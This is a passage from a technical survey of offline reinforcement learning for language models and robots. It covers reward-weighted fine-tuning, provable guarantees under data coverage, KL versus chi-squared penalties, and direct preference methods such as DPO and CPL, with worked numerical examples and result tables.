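| Picture, brief-reply penalty | −6.57 | −7.63 | −9.13 | −15.16 |
| Reddit, toxicity | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.74 | −3.51 |
| Reddit, recorded upvotes | 9.83 | 6.23 | 7.06 | 4.87 |

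All four methods tie on the basic reward, for which the recorded conversations were already nearly optimal. They differ when the reward favours behaviour that is rare in the data. On the yes/no task, the one-step method achieves most of ILQL's improvement over plain fine-tuning, scoring only 0.34 below ILQL.

The Reddit scores need more caution because they come from a classifier, trained on a separate part of the data, that predicted whether a comment would receive upvotes. The score of 9.83 therefore measures success with that classifier, not with readers. The agent that scored 9.83 also scored −5.00 for toxicity, worse than plain fine-tuning. That score, with no reported variation, suggests that nearly every comment was moderately toxic, and perhaps that the agent had settled on a narrow style.

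*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ILQL with filtered fine-tuning and a Decision Transformer on three sets of task conversations, such as customer service and cinema bookings. A reply earned a reward of 1 if an automatic measure scored it as close enough in meaning to the human one. Filtered fine-tuning and the Decision Transformer improved the average reward by 1.5 to 5 per cent over the original model. ILQL was better at ranking the original model's replies than at writing its own, so the study evaluated it as a ranker.

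They argue that Q-learning has less to offer here because the state contains the entire text. Once two replies differ in one token, they can never reach the same state again, so Q-learning cannot join the first half of one to the second half of the other. In the film example, a filter that kept only reviews scoring 1 would also find the unusual opening if the log contained enough of them. ILQL's results on the picture game suggest that Q-learning can help more in longer tasks with several exchanges.

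These experiments used models with at most 355 million parameters. *Q-SFT*, which proposes another way to learn Q through fine-tuning, describes value-based offline methods as particularly hard to scale to large language models. Much of the later work therefore drops the value function and weights whole responses.

### Weights from human preferences

A reward model trained on human comparisons of paired responses can supply the weights. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains such a model, uses it to score a fixed collection of responses, and then fine-tunes on the responses whose scores pass a threshold, on all responses weighted by their scores, or on all responses with the score as an extra input.

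*Leftover Lunch* (2023) weights each response by its advantage and drops those with a negative advantage. About 36 per cent of upvoted replies had a negative advantage, compared with 48 per cent of downvoted ones. Models trained only on downvoted replies performed almost as well as those trained on upvoted replies. An individual vote is therefore a rough guide to which text is worth imitating, at least by the reward used in that experiment. A variant that weights each token separately also produced more diverse output.

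### Weights from another model's ratings

Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o ratings instead of human judgments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fixed three-step conversations, with 500 tasks from each of six datasets. Their method ReFit multiplies the log-likelihood of a conversation by its rating. A variant, SWiFt, first subtracts the average rating for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, conversations rated between 9 and 10 would all get nearly the same weight, and training on them would be close to plain imitation.

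When the model wrote out its reasoning, SWiFt averaged 65.9 per cent accuracy over the six datasets, compared with 63.4 for ReFit and 57.3 for fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve experiments with and without written reasoning. But with written reasoning, its average rating was lower than the untrained model's on three of the six datasets, even though it had trained on the rating. On the database-query task, the rating fell from 5.65 to 4.87 while accuracy rose from 20 to 65 per cent. Better ratings cannot explain that improvement, so the accuracy figures are weaker evidence for reward weighting than they first appear.

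*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) weights whole responses by their exponentiated advantages. The method is online, because it collects new responses from the current model in each round, but the paper also compares this weighting with a baseline fine-tuned on the best of several responses. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the weighted model's answers beat reference answers 92.7 per cent of the time on a helpfulness test, against 88.3 per cent for the baseline. The two were nearly level on summarising Reddit posts, at 98.3 and 98.1 per cent. The weights also include a factor that discourages departures from the original model, so the advantages may not explain the whole difference.

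Their method, like earlier ones, standardises the advantages and clips the weights. *AWLS* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, instead rescales advantages to lie between 0 and 1 so that the weights cannot overflow. The largest weight is then at most R = exp(1/β) times the smallest, and the effective sample size of a batch of n examples is at least 4nR/(1 + R)². This lower bound is 79 per cent of the batch at β = 1 but only 2.7 per cent at β = 0.2, so a few examples can still dominate training when β is small.

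### Weights from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run a test, which removes most of the uncertainty about the reward. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult problems. A second language model compared them with the known solutions. The researchers discarded problems whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, along with very long correct answers. This left 14,512 correct answers with a reward of +1 and 15,703 wrong ones with a reward of −1.

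A positively weighted log-likelihood can never exceed zero, but with a negative weight it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Lu and colleagues therefore maximise R · π(y | x)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens. The gradient of this objective is the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by R · π(y | x)^(1/n)/n, so the weight on a wrong answer shrinks as the answer becomes less probable.

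On AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.9 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 84.2 to 85.6 per cent on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems, so the gains correspond to about 1.6 and 0.4 problems, although each figure averages 32 attempts per problem. The answers also became 36 and 53 per cent longer, respectively. The paper does not report plain fine-tuning on the same correct answers, so its results do not show how much the negative examples helped.

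Choi and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison on three smaller models in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. They drew eight solutions per problem from each model and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | +1/−1 weights | +1/−1 with future weights |
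|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Wrong answers carried useful information for the two Qwen models but hardly any for Llama, whose accuracy eventually collapsed in longer training with +1/−1 weights. Oh and colleagues attribute the problem to text that wrong solutions can share with right ones, such as definitions and correct early steps. Lowering the probability of a wrong solution also lowers the probability of this shared text. They found that both correct and wrong solutions became less probable during training.

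The weight π(y | x)^(1/n) shrinks as a wrong answer becomes less likely, but by then the shared steps may also have become less likely. Oh and colleagues compute the weight from an estimate of the future policy, which they obtain by extrapolating the change since the start of training. If the probabilities of two tokens have moved from 50:50 to 40:60, extrapolating by twice that change gives 23:77. The weight on a declining wrong answer therefore drops earlier. This method produced the results in the last column of the table and kept longer Llama training stable.

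Another way to protect the shared steps is to score them separately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) returns to a learned value function, which can give a sound step a high value even when the final answer is wrong. It reports higher accuracy than filtered fine-tuning and DPO across several model sizes, and also uses the value function to guide a search over possible steps during generation.

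### Weights from the model's own probabilities

Some recent methods leave the reward at 0 or 1 and change the weights on the correct answers. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, weight each response by the ratio π/μ, which tightens the lower bound on expected reward. They report 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024. The ratio can become extreme for a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent more probable under π than under μ, the ratio is about 21,000. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests Qin and Springenberg's method and, following their settings, limits the ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8.

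*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* also describes DFT, a method that weights each correct token by the model's current probability for it. This weighting can make the model's outputs less varied even when every example is right. Multiplying the gradient of log π by π gives the gradient of π, so training maximises the average of π(a | s) over the recorded tokens. If 60 per cent of correct solutions continue with one token and 40 per cent with another, plain fine-tuning learns those proportions, while the exact optimum of DFT assigns all probability to the first token.

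*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the opposite concern, that giving full weight to questions the model has already mastered adds noise and slows learning on harder ones. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prepares the model for later online training by weighting tokens according to how their probabilities under the model in training compare with those under the model that generated the data. These weights can differ from token to token, but they measure how well the text matches the model's current behaviour, not how much each token contributed to a correct answer.

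## What can be proved about fixed comparison data (2023–2026)

Since 2023, theorists have proved how many comparisons are enough to learn a good policy and have described logs from which no algorithm can learn one. These results address whether a new log contains enough information before anyone trains on it, while experiments show only how a method did on one log. The results depend on coverage and on how the algorithm treats rewards that the comparisons leave uncertain.

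### Coverage as a number

Let d_π(s, a) be the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a at a given step. The coverage coefficient of π, which the literature also calls its concentrability coefficient, is

C(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

It equals 1 when π is the behaviour policy μ. It is 100 if π always takes an action that μ takes once in 100 runs, and infinite if π does something that μ never does.

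Suppose a robot arm chooses once whether to pull or twist a handle, and every recording shows a pull. Pulling is worth 0.5, and twisting is worth either 1 or 0. People can only compare pulls with pulls, so their answers follow the same distribution in both cases, and any algorithm must twist with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 0.5(1 − p) if twisting is worth 1, and 0.5p if it is worth 0. The two losses sum to 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25, however many comparisons people make. A useful guarantee can therefore only compare the learned policy with policies that the recordings cover.

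### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm with such a guarantee:

1. Fit a reward function r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as r̂ does.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over the kept rewards r, of J_r(π) − J_r(μ_ref).

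Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward of π under r, and μ_ref is a reference, usually the behaviour that produced one side of each pair. Step 3 subtracts the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

For example, suppose a slow pull has a gain over the reference of between 0.1 and 0.3 under the kept rewards, and 0.2 under r̂. A twist, which is rare in the log, has a gain of between −0.5 and +1.3 under the kept rewards, and 0.4 under r̂. A learner that uses only r̂ chooses the twist. The pessimistic learner compares the worst cases, 0.1 and −0.5, and chooses the pull.

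For any target policy π†, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ c · C_r · κ · √(log(N/δ) / n)

where π̂ is the learned policy, J without a subscript uses the true reward, n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant and N measures the size of the class of reward functions. In words, the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and grows with poor coverage of the target. The factor C_r measures how much larger a reward function's error can be on the target's behaviour than on the logged pairs.

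The factor κ reflects how little people's choices reveal about the size of the difference when one recording is much better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better recording 98 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 4 and 99 per cent when they differ by 5, so it takes many answers to tell these differences apart. κ is about 5 if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5, in which case the guarantee requires almost 900 times as many comparisons.

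The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, that rewards are bounded, that choices follow the assumed preference model, and that the learner knows how actions change the state. A second version estimates how actions change the state from the log and adds an error term. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is hard to compute in general, and suggest replacing the strict set of plausible rewards with a penalty.

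When judges compare two actions in the same state, the relevant range is that of the advantage, which can be much smaller than that of the total reward. If the best action always leads by a clear margin, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε for an allowed loss of ε, compared with 1/ε² for whole recordings. However, the analysis assumes that judges know how each action will turn out in the long run.

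### Why covering one good policy can be enough

With high probability, the true reward is among the kept rewards. A policy's worst-case gain over the reference then never exceeds its true gain, which gives

true gain of π̂ ≥ worst-case gain of π̂ ≥ worst-case gain of π†

The second inequality holds because the algorithm chose π̂ to maximize the worst-case gain. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true and worst-case gains of π†. This gap depends only on reward errors for the target and the reference, so even a large overestimate of another policy's reward does not increase this bound.

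If the learner simply maximises r̂, the bound must also include the error on π̂. That error may be large because the learner chose π̂ for its high rating under r̂, so a guarantee needs good coverage of every policy the learner might return. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the policy from plain maximum likelihood can fail in this way, while their pessimistic version achieves a nearly optimal rate under a coverage assumption. Their analysis covers rewards linear in known features, and Zhan and colleagues extend it to general reward classes.

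The two-stage pipeline has the same problem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) bounds the loss from fitting a reward and then running any offline algorithm on it. The bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, because the reward is already fixed when the algorithm chooses a policy. P-IQL is such a pipeline, but an upper bound does not show that P-IQL needs this much coverage on any particular log.

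Even pessimistic methods assume that people's choices reflect an underlying reward. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can represent their preferences, and the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to find such a policy just because the data cover it, even with unlimited comparisons and only two candidate preference models.

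### Covering steps or covering whole recordings

A stricter coefficient compares the probabilities of whole recordings. Suppose μ chooses evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, the target always takes the same one, and the actions do not affect the state. The coefficient is then 2 for single steps but 2²⁰, or about a million, for whole recordings.

Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single steps is not enough in general. In a version of their example, there are two moves, each fast or slow, and every recording contains one of each. The reward is either 1 for each fast move or 1 for each slow move. Every recording totals 1 in both cases, so either recording in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. The best policy earns 2 by making both moves fast in the first case and both slow in the second. No algorithm can tell from the comparisons which case it is in, so any algorithm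 earns 1 when averaged over the two cases.

Jia and colleagues nevertheless prove a bound for comparisons that depends only on single-step coverage. They assume that the data come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. If the state does not record the earlier move, such a policy that sometimes goes fast–slow and sometimes slow–fast must also sometimes go fast–fast and slow–slow, and comparing those recordings would settle the question. Their proof uses the fact that, given the current state, the past does not help predict the future, so a reward error in the first half of a recording cannot reliably cancel an error in the second half.

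A log that mixes two operators, one who always goes fast then slow and one who always goes slow then fast, violates this assumption. Many logs mix policies, including the drawer dataset, which has four policies of differing skill. The weaker condition doesn't help with language models, because their state contains all the text so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole response.

### A pessimistic actor–critic for comparisons

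*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives an algorithm, preference-based OPAC, that needs step-level coverage of the best policy alone. It repeats two steps:

1. Choose the reward and value functions that make the current policy look worst compared with the recorded actions. Penalise them for contradicting the comparisons or the recursion that links each Q-value to the next.
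2. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by exp(Q/η), where η acts as a temperature, and rescale.

The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random and follows it for a whole run. Step 1 guards against overestimation by lowering the values of actions that the policy favours but that don't appear in the log. Step 2 resembles the update in advantage-weighted regression, but it also uses the values of unseen actions.

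The leading term of the loss is of order

H² √(C/n)

where H is the horizon (the number of steps in a run), C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy and n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that both recordings in each pair come from one policy that chooses actions from the current state, and that the function classes are rich enough for the true reward and the value recursion. With step rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is H. Keeping the loss at a fixed fraction of H therefore takes four times as many comparisons when the horizon doubles. This calculation leaves out constants that depend on the preference model and the range of returns. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the corresponding factor κ can grow exponentially with H if total rewards grow with H.

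Learners that see only the total reward for each trajectory cannot avoid the factor H². The proof uses a problem with two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one number. The paper does not prove a matching lower bound for learning from comparisons.

Learning becomes far harder if a run counts only when every step succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps has two possible actions, only one of them correct. Almost every random recording fails, and the failures give very little information about which steps were right. The paper proves that with n labelled recordings of H steps, the expected loss is at least ¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)), even when the coverage coefficient is at most 2. For H = 20 and 10,000 recordings, this lower bound is 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reducing the expected loss below 0.125 takes more than 262,000 recordings. Comparisons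 based only on final success contain no more information than these labels. The theorem does not cover judges who prefer a near miss to an early failure, because their preferences give information beyond final success. Learning stays efficient for objectives in which a change in one step's reward can still be detected in both the overall score and the value recursion.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

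Weighted maximum likelihood keeps the policy near the data through a KL penalty, which might seem to make it pessimistic. Huang and colleagues argue that KL is the wrong measure for this purpose. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, in a problem with one decision,

average reward error under π ≤ √(C₁(π) × mean squared reward error under μ)

where C₁(π) is the average of π(a)/μ(a) over the actions that π takes. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, C₁ is the chi-squared divergence between π and μ. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it barely responds when the ratio becomes extreme.

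For example, let π take one action 20 per cent of the time and otherwise behave like μ. If μ takes that action once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 0.88 and C₁ is 41. If μ takes it once in 100,000 times, the KL divergence only doubles, to 1.80, while C₁ rises to about 4,000. In the second case, a log of 1,000 comparisons, which records 2,000 actions, would probably not include the action, so any estimate of the action's reward would be a guess.

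The two penalties also lead to different policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the policy can multiply an action's probability by up to about 22,000 with a KL penalty. With a chi-squared penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four actions. A safe action worth 0.5 makes up half the log. Two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. A fourth action, also worth 0, makes up the rest. In a log of 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither rare action appears, and the fitted reward may then give the value of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.05 takes the wrong rare action 96 per cent of the time. With the same reward and β, a policy with both penalties takes the safe action 99 per cent of the time.

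Raising β to 0.15 would also fix most of the problem here, because the KL-penalised policy would then choose the safe action 94 per cent of the time. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works well for the KL penalty. Adding a term that imitates the recorded responses does not restore the guarantee either.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/μ) with π/μ + log(π/μ). With a well-chosen β, its regret against any policy π† is of order √(C₁(π†)/n), times constants that grow exponentially with the range of the reward. The best β depends on the coverage of π†, which the user does not know.

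An experiment compared χPO with DPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. At β = 0.005, after one pass through the data, χPO won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 14.7 per cent. At the more usual β = 0.05, which gave the best results for each method, the figures were 56.5 and 55.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The same β penalises departures from the reference model more strongly in χPO, so the experiment shows that χPO tolerates a poor setting better, but it doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

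### What weighted maximum likelihood inherits

The exact policy that weighted maximum likelihood approximates has the same exponential form as the KL-penalised policy. Wang and colleagues prove that this policy is at least as good as μ under the reward used to compute the advantages. If that reward is r̂, the policy is at least as good as μ under r̂ but may be worse under the true reward.

Training on recorded actions gives some extra protection. In the four-action example, if neither rare action appears in the log, the weighted sum has no term for either, and a policy stored as a table would never take them. A single recording is enough to remove that protection. Suppose the worthless rare action appears once, wins its only comparison by chance and gets a fitted reward of 1. At β = 0.05, its weight is e²⁰, which is 22 times the combined weight of 1,000 recordings of the safe action, each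 with weight e¹⁰.

Capping the weights at 100, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, would prevent this. If rewards are measured relative to their average of 0.25, the weights for both actions reach the cap, so the single recording counts no more than any recording of the safe action. But the cap is the same whether an estimate is based on one recording or a thousand, whereas a pessimistic learner would rely more on the estimate based on a thousand.

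Weighted maximum likelihood can still have the weaker kind of guarantee, which depends on the coverage of the policy the learner returns. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the exact policy's coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β). This bound is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient.

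## Training the policy directly on comparisons (2023–2026)

In 2023, several research groups dropped the separate reward model and began training the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes a training stage and its errors. It can also keep the policy less close to the data, because most of the new losses depend only on the relative probabilities the policy gives to two recorded options, whereas weighted maximum likelihood raises the probability of recorded behaviour.

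### Solving for the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), started from the exponential policy behind advantage-weighted regression. For a prompt x and a response y,

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here μ is a reference model, normally the language model after ordinary fine-tuning. If another model wrote the recorded responses, Rafailov and colleagues first fit the reference to the preferred ones. The usual method puts a learned reward into the formula and then searches for the policy. DPO solves the formula for the reward instead:

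r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too long to compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

P(person prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(β log(π*(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x)))

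DPO replaces π* with the trainable network π_θ and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded pairs. The term β log(π_θ/μ) then serves as the reward.

Each training step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The step size is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the implied reward favours y⁺ by 2, and 0.88 if it favours y⁻ by 2. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the language model's output could degenerate.

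Rafailov et al. also prove that expressing the reward in terms of the policy loses no generality, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written this way, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard online algorithm, on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

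### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. People preferred the first to the second, and nobody judged the third. The table gives the loss of four policies under DPO at β = 0.1 and under weighted likelihood. The weighted likelihood uses weights from a reward model, 8/9 for the first response and 1/9 for the second.

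| Policy | DPO loss | Weighted-likelihood loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (reference) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.08, 0.01, 0.91 | 0.59 | 2.76 | 1.21 |
| 0.89, 0.11, 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, which is 8 in every row except the first. A policy that writes the unjudged response 91 per cent of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes the preferred response 80 per cent of the time. The weighted likelihood differs clearly between the two policies, and its optimum gives the unjudged response zero probability.

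*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO, through the reference model. That is true of the derivation, but the loss evaluates the reference model only on recorded responses. The KL column shows how far a policy can move without changing the loss.

The ambiguity remains even with a separate reward model. The policy (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) is the exact KL-penalised optimum for a reward that rates the third response 0.31 above the first at β = 0.1, and no comparison rules out such a reward. Weighted likelihood avoids the problem because its policy step does not require a reward for the third response. However, it suppresses the third response even if that response is the best of the three.

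The DPO loss permits this drift but does not force it. If the policy is a table with one adjustable score per response, gradient descent raises the score of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Starting from the reference, the policy reaches a ratio of 8 at about (0.77, 0.10, 0.14), so the unjudged response has lost probability. In a neural network, one parameter affects many responses. When two responses share most of their text, as Oh and colleagues observed of right and wrong solutions in mathematics, lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other, and the lost probability must go to other responses.

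### Evidence from trained models

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, first looked for this drift in a small problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The comparisons covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

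They also prove that every policy the reward-model route can produce minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by that route. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives a probability of zero to a response that does not appear in the comparisons. The KL penalty therefore excludes that response whatever its reward, but the DPO loss still allows the trained policy to give it a probability of 0.9. The proof matters less for language models because they give every string of tokens some probability.

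Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset of human judgments about safety and helpfulness, varying the starting model and the training pairs. They used other models to score the results and measured helpfulness relative to a published model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
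| DPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's own responses, which brings the reference model closer to the comparison data, raised the safety rate by 16 points. This is consistent with DPO performing worse when the model's usual output differs from the recorded responses. However, the fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

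DPO failed completely on competitive programming. Xu and colleagues used it to train a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect programs from a fixed dataset. After one pass, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 15.2 per cent after plain fine-tuning, and it wrote many meaningless fragments of code. A dataset of real programs is unlikely to contain such fragments, so they are the study's clearest sign that probability had moved to text outside the dataset. When DPO was trained on labelled programs that the model itself had written, the model still solved only 3.2 per cent, so a mismatch between the model and the dataset cannot be the whole explanation.

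This failure does not always occur. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 rated DPO's answers above the recorded preferred answers in 55 per cent of cases and below them in 24 per cent.

### From rewards to advantages

DPO's cancellation needs two responses to the same prompt. Two clips of a robot usually pass through different states, each with its own normalising term, and these terms do not cancel. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) gets round this with its assumption that people compare sums of advantages. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour and in which the optimal policy satisfies

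A*(s, a) = β log π*(a | s)

The paper writes α where this equation has β. An advantage already has the value of the state subtracted, so no normalising term is left over. Putting the policy into the preference model gives

P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₀) = σ(β Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over ξ₁ − β Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over ξ₀)

CPL trains the policy without a reward model or a value function. It predicts which of two clips people will prefer from the probabilities the policy gives the recorded actions, and it trains the policy to make the recorded preferences more probable. For example, suppose each clip has two steps, and the policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.5 in the first clip and 0.25 in the second. With β and γ both equal to 1, CPL predicts that people will prefer the first clip 80 per cent of the time. Given unlimited comparisons that follow this preference model, and a flexible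 enough network, CPL recovers the optimal policy. DPO is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start from the same state, once the formula includes a reference policy.

With a limited number of comparisons, CPL, like DPO, can give high probability to actions that no one judged. The paper gives an example with three actions in which people are evenly split between the first two and never judge the third. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then have equal loss.

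In continuous control, the policy can also overshoot the preferred action. In its main manipulation experiments, CPL treats the log-probability of an action as minus its squared distance from the policy's action. Suppose that in one state people preferred a torque of 0.2 to a torque of −0.2. If the policy applies a torque of a, the difference between the two squared distances is 0.8a, so the loss keeps falling as a increases past 0.2, up to the motor's maximum torque. Weighted likelihood with positive weights would instead fit a weighted average of the two torques, which lies between them.

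### Pulling the policy back to the data

CPL's main remedy comes from DPPO (direct preference-based policy optimisation), a 2023 method by Gaon An and colleagues. The remedy multiplies the rejected clip's log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1, which the CPL experiments on manipulation set to 0.5. With that value, the best action in the torque example is 0.6, which is finite but still three times the torque that people preferred.

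For the three responses, the CPL loss with β = 1 and λ = 0.5 is 0.33 for the policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 0.81 for (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which breaks the tie in favour of the policy that makes the recorded responses more probable. The paper proves more generally that, of two comparisons with equal loss before the change, the one whose recorded actions are more probable has the lower loss after it. This result does not set a minimum for the probability of recorded behaviour. A policy that keeps the preferred response at 0.08 and cuts the rejected one to one in a million has a loss of only 0.012, although it produces the unjudged response 92 per cent of the time.

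Adding a likelihood term is stricter, and one variant of CPL does this with the ordinary imitation loss on recorded actions. In the DPO example, if −log π(y⁺) is added with a coefficient of 1, lowering π(y⁺) from 0.8 to 0.08 increases that term by 2.3. The DPO loss at the reference is 0.69, so no improvement in the ratio could offset that increase. CPL's main results nevertheless use λ instead, because it performed best in the experiments. Huang and colleagues proved that even a likelihood term does not restore a guarantee based on coverage.

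### CPL against P-IQL

The main test of CPL used six Meta-World tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a policy to roughly 50 per cent success, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut them into segments of 64 steps. They derived preferences from a fully trained agent's value function. The dense dataset contained comparisons between every pair of 2,500 segments, while the sparse dataset contained 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments, each used once.

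P-IQL used the same comparisons, with τ = 0.7 and β = 1/3. When the policies received object positions as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with either dense or sparse data. With camera images and dense data, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and sparse data, the two performed roughly equally. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

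*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) repeated the CPL runs on object positions. The table gives the original success rate in per cent, followed by the repeated one.

| Task | Recorded policy | CPL, dense data | CPL, sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 80.0 / 76.0 | 83.2 / 69.1 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 24.5 / 24.9 | 29.8 / 25.5 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 80.0 / 75.5 | 77.9 / 74.4 |
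| Drawer open | 60.1 | 83.6 / 87.6 | 79.1 / 80.9 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 61.1 / 45.3 | 56.4 / 41.1 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 70.4 / 74.5 | 81.2 / 80.5 |

CPL improved on the recorded policy in every case, in both the original and repeated runs. In the repeated runs, only the plate-slide results were lower than the original ones by more than the new researchers could attribute to chance.

The comparison with P-IQL favors CPL in several ways. The labels follow the advantage model exactly, while P-IQL fits a model in which preferences depend on total reward. The researchers argue that an advantage is an especially informative reward, so P-IQL should benefit from it too. They also tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for larger datasets, where P-IQL's reward model began to underfit. Some of CPL's lead on dense data may therefore come from tuning. Each score is the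 peak of the average learning curve, and finding that peak requires running the policy.

Human comparisons gave a less clear result. The CPL researchers tested the method on four locomotion datasets with 100 or 500 human judgments each. They first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label more of the log. CPL averaged 84.8, P-IQL 80.1 and Preference Transformer 88.1. CPL led P-IQL by 109.1 to 88.6 on one Hopper dataset and trailed by 48.3 to 71.6 on one Walker dataset. The researchers suggest that the person who labelled the Walker data followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

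*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* applies the contrastive approach to logs in which rewards are rare, to avoid value functions that are too optimistic about poorly covered states.

### Methods that keep more of the imitation

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL), remove the reward network but keep the weighted update. For a fixed policy, Q determines the reward:

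r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected V(s′))

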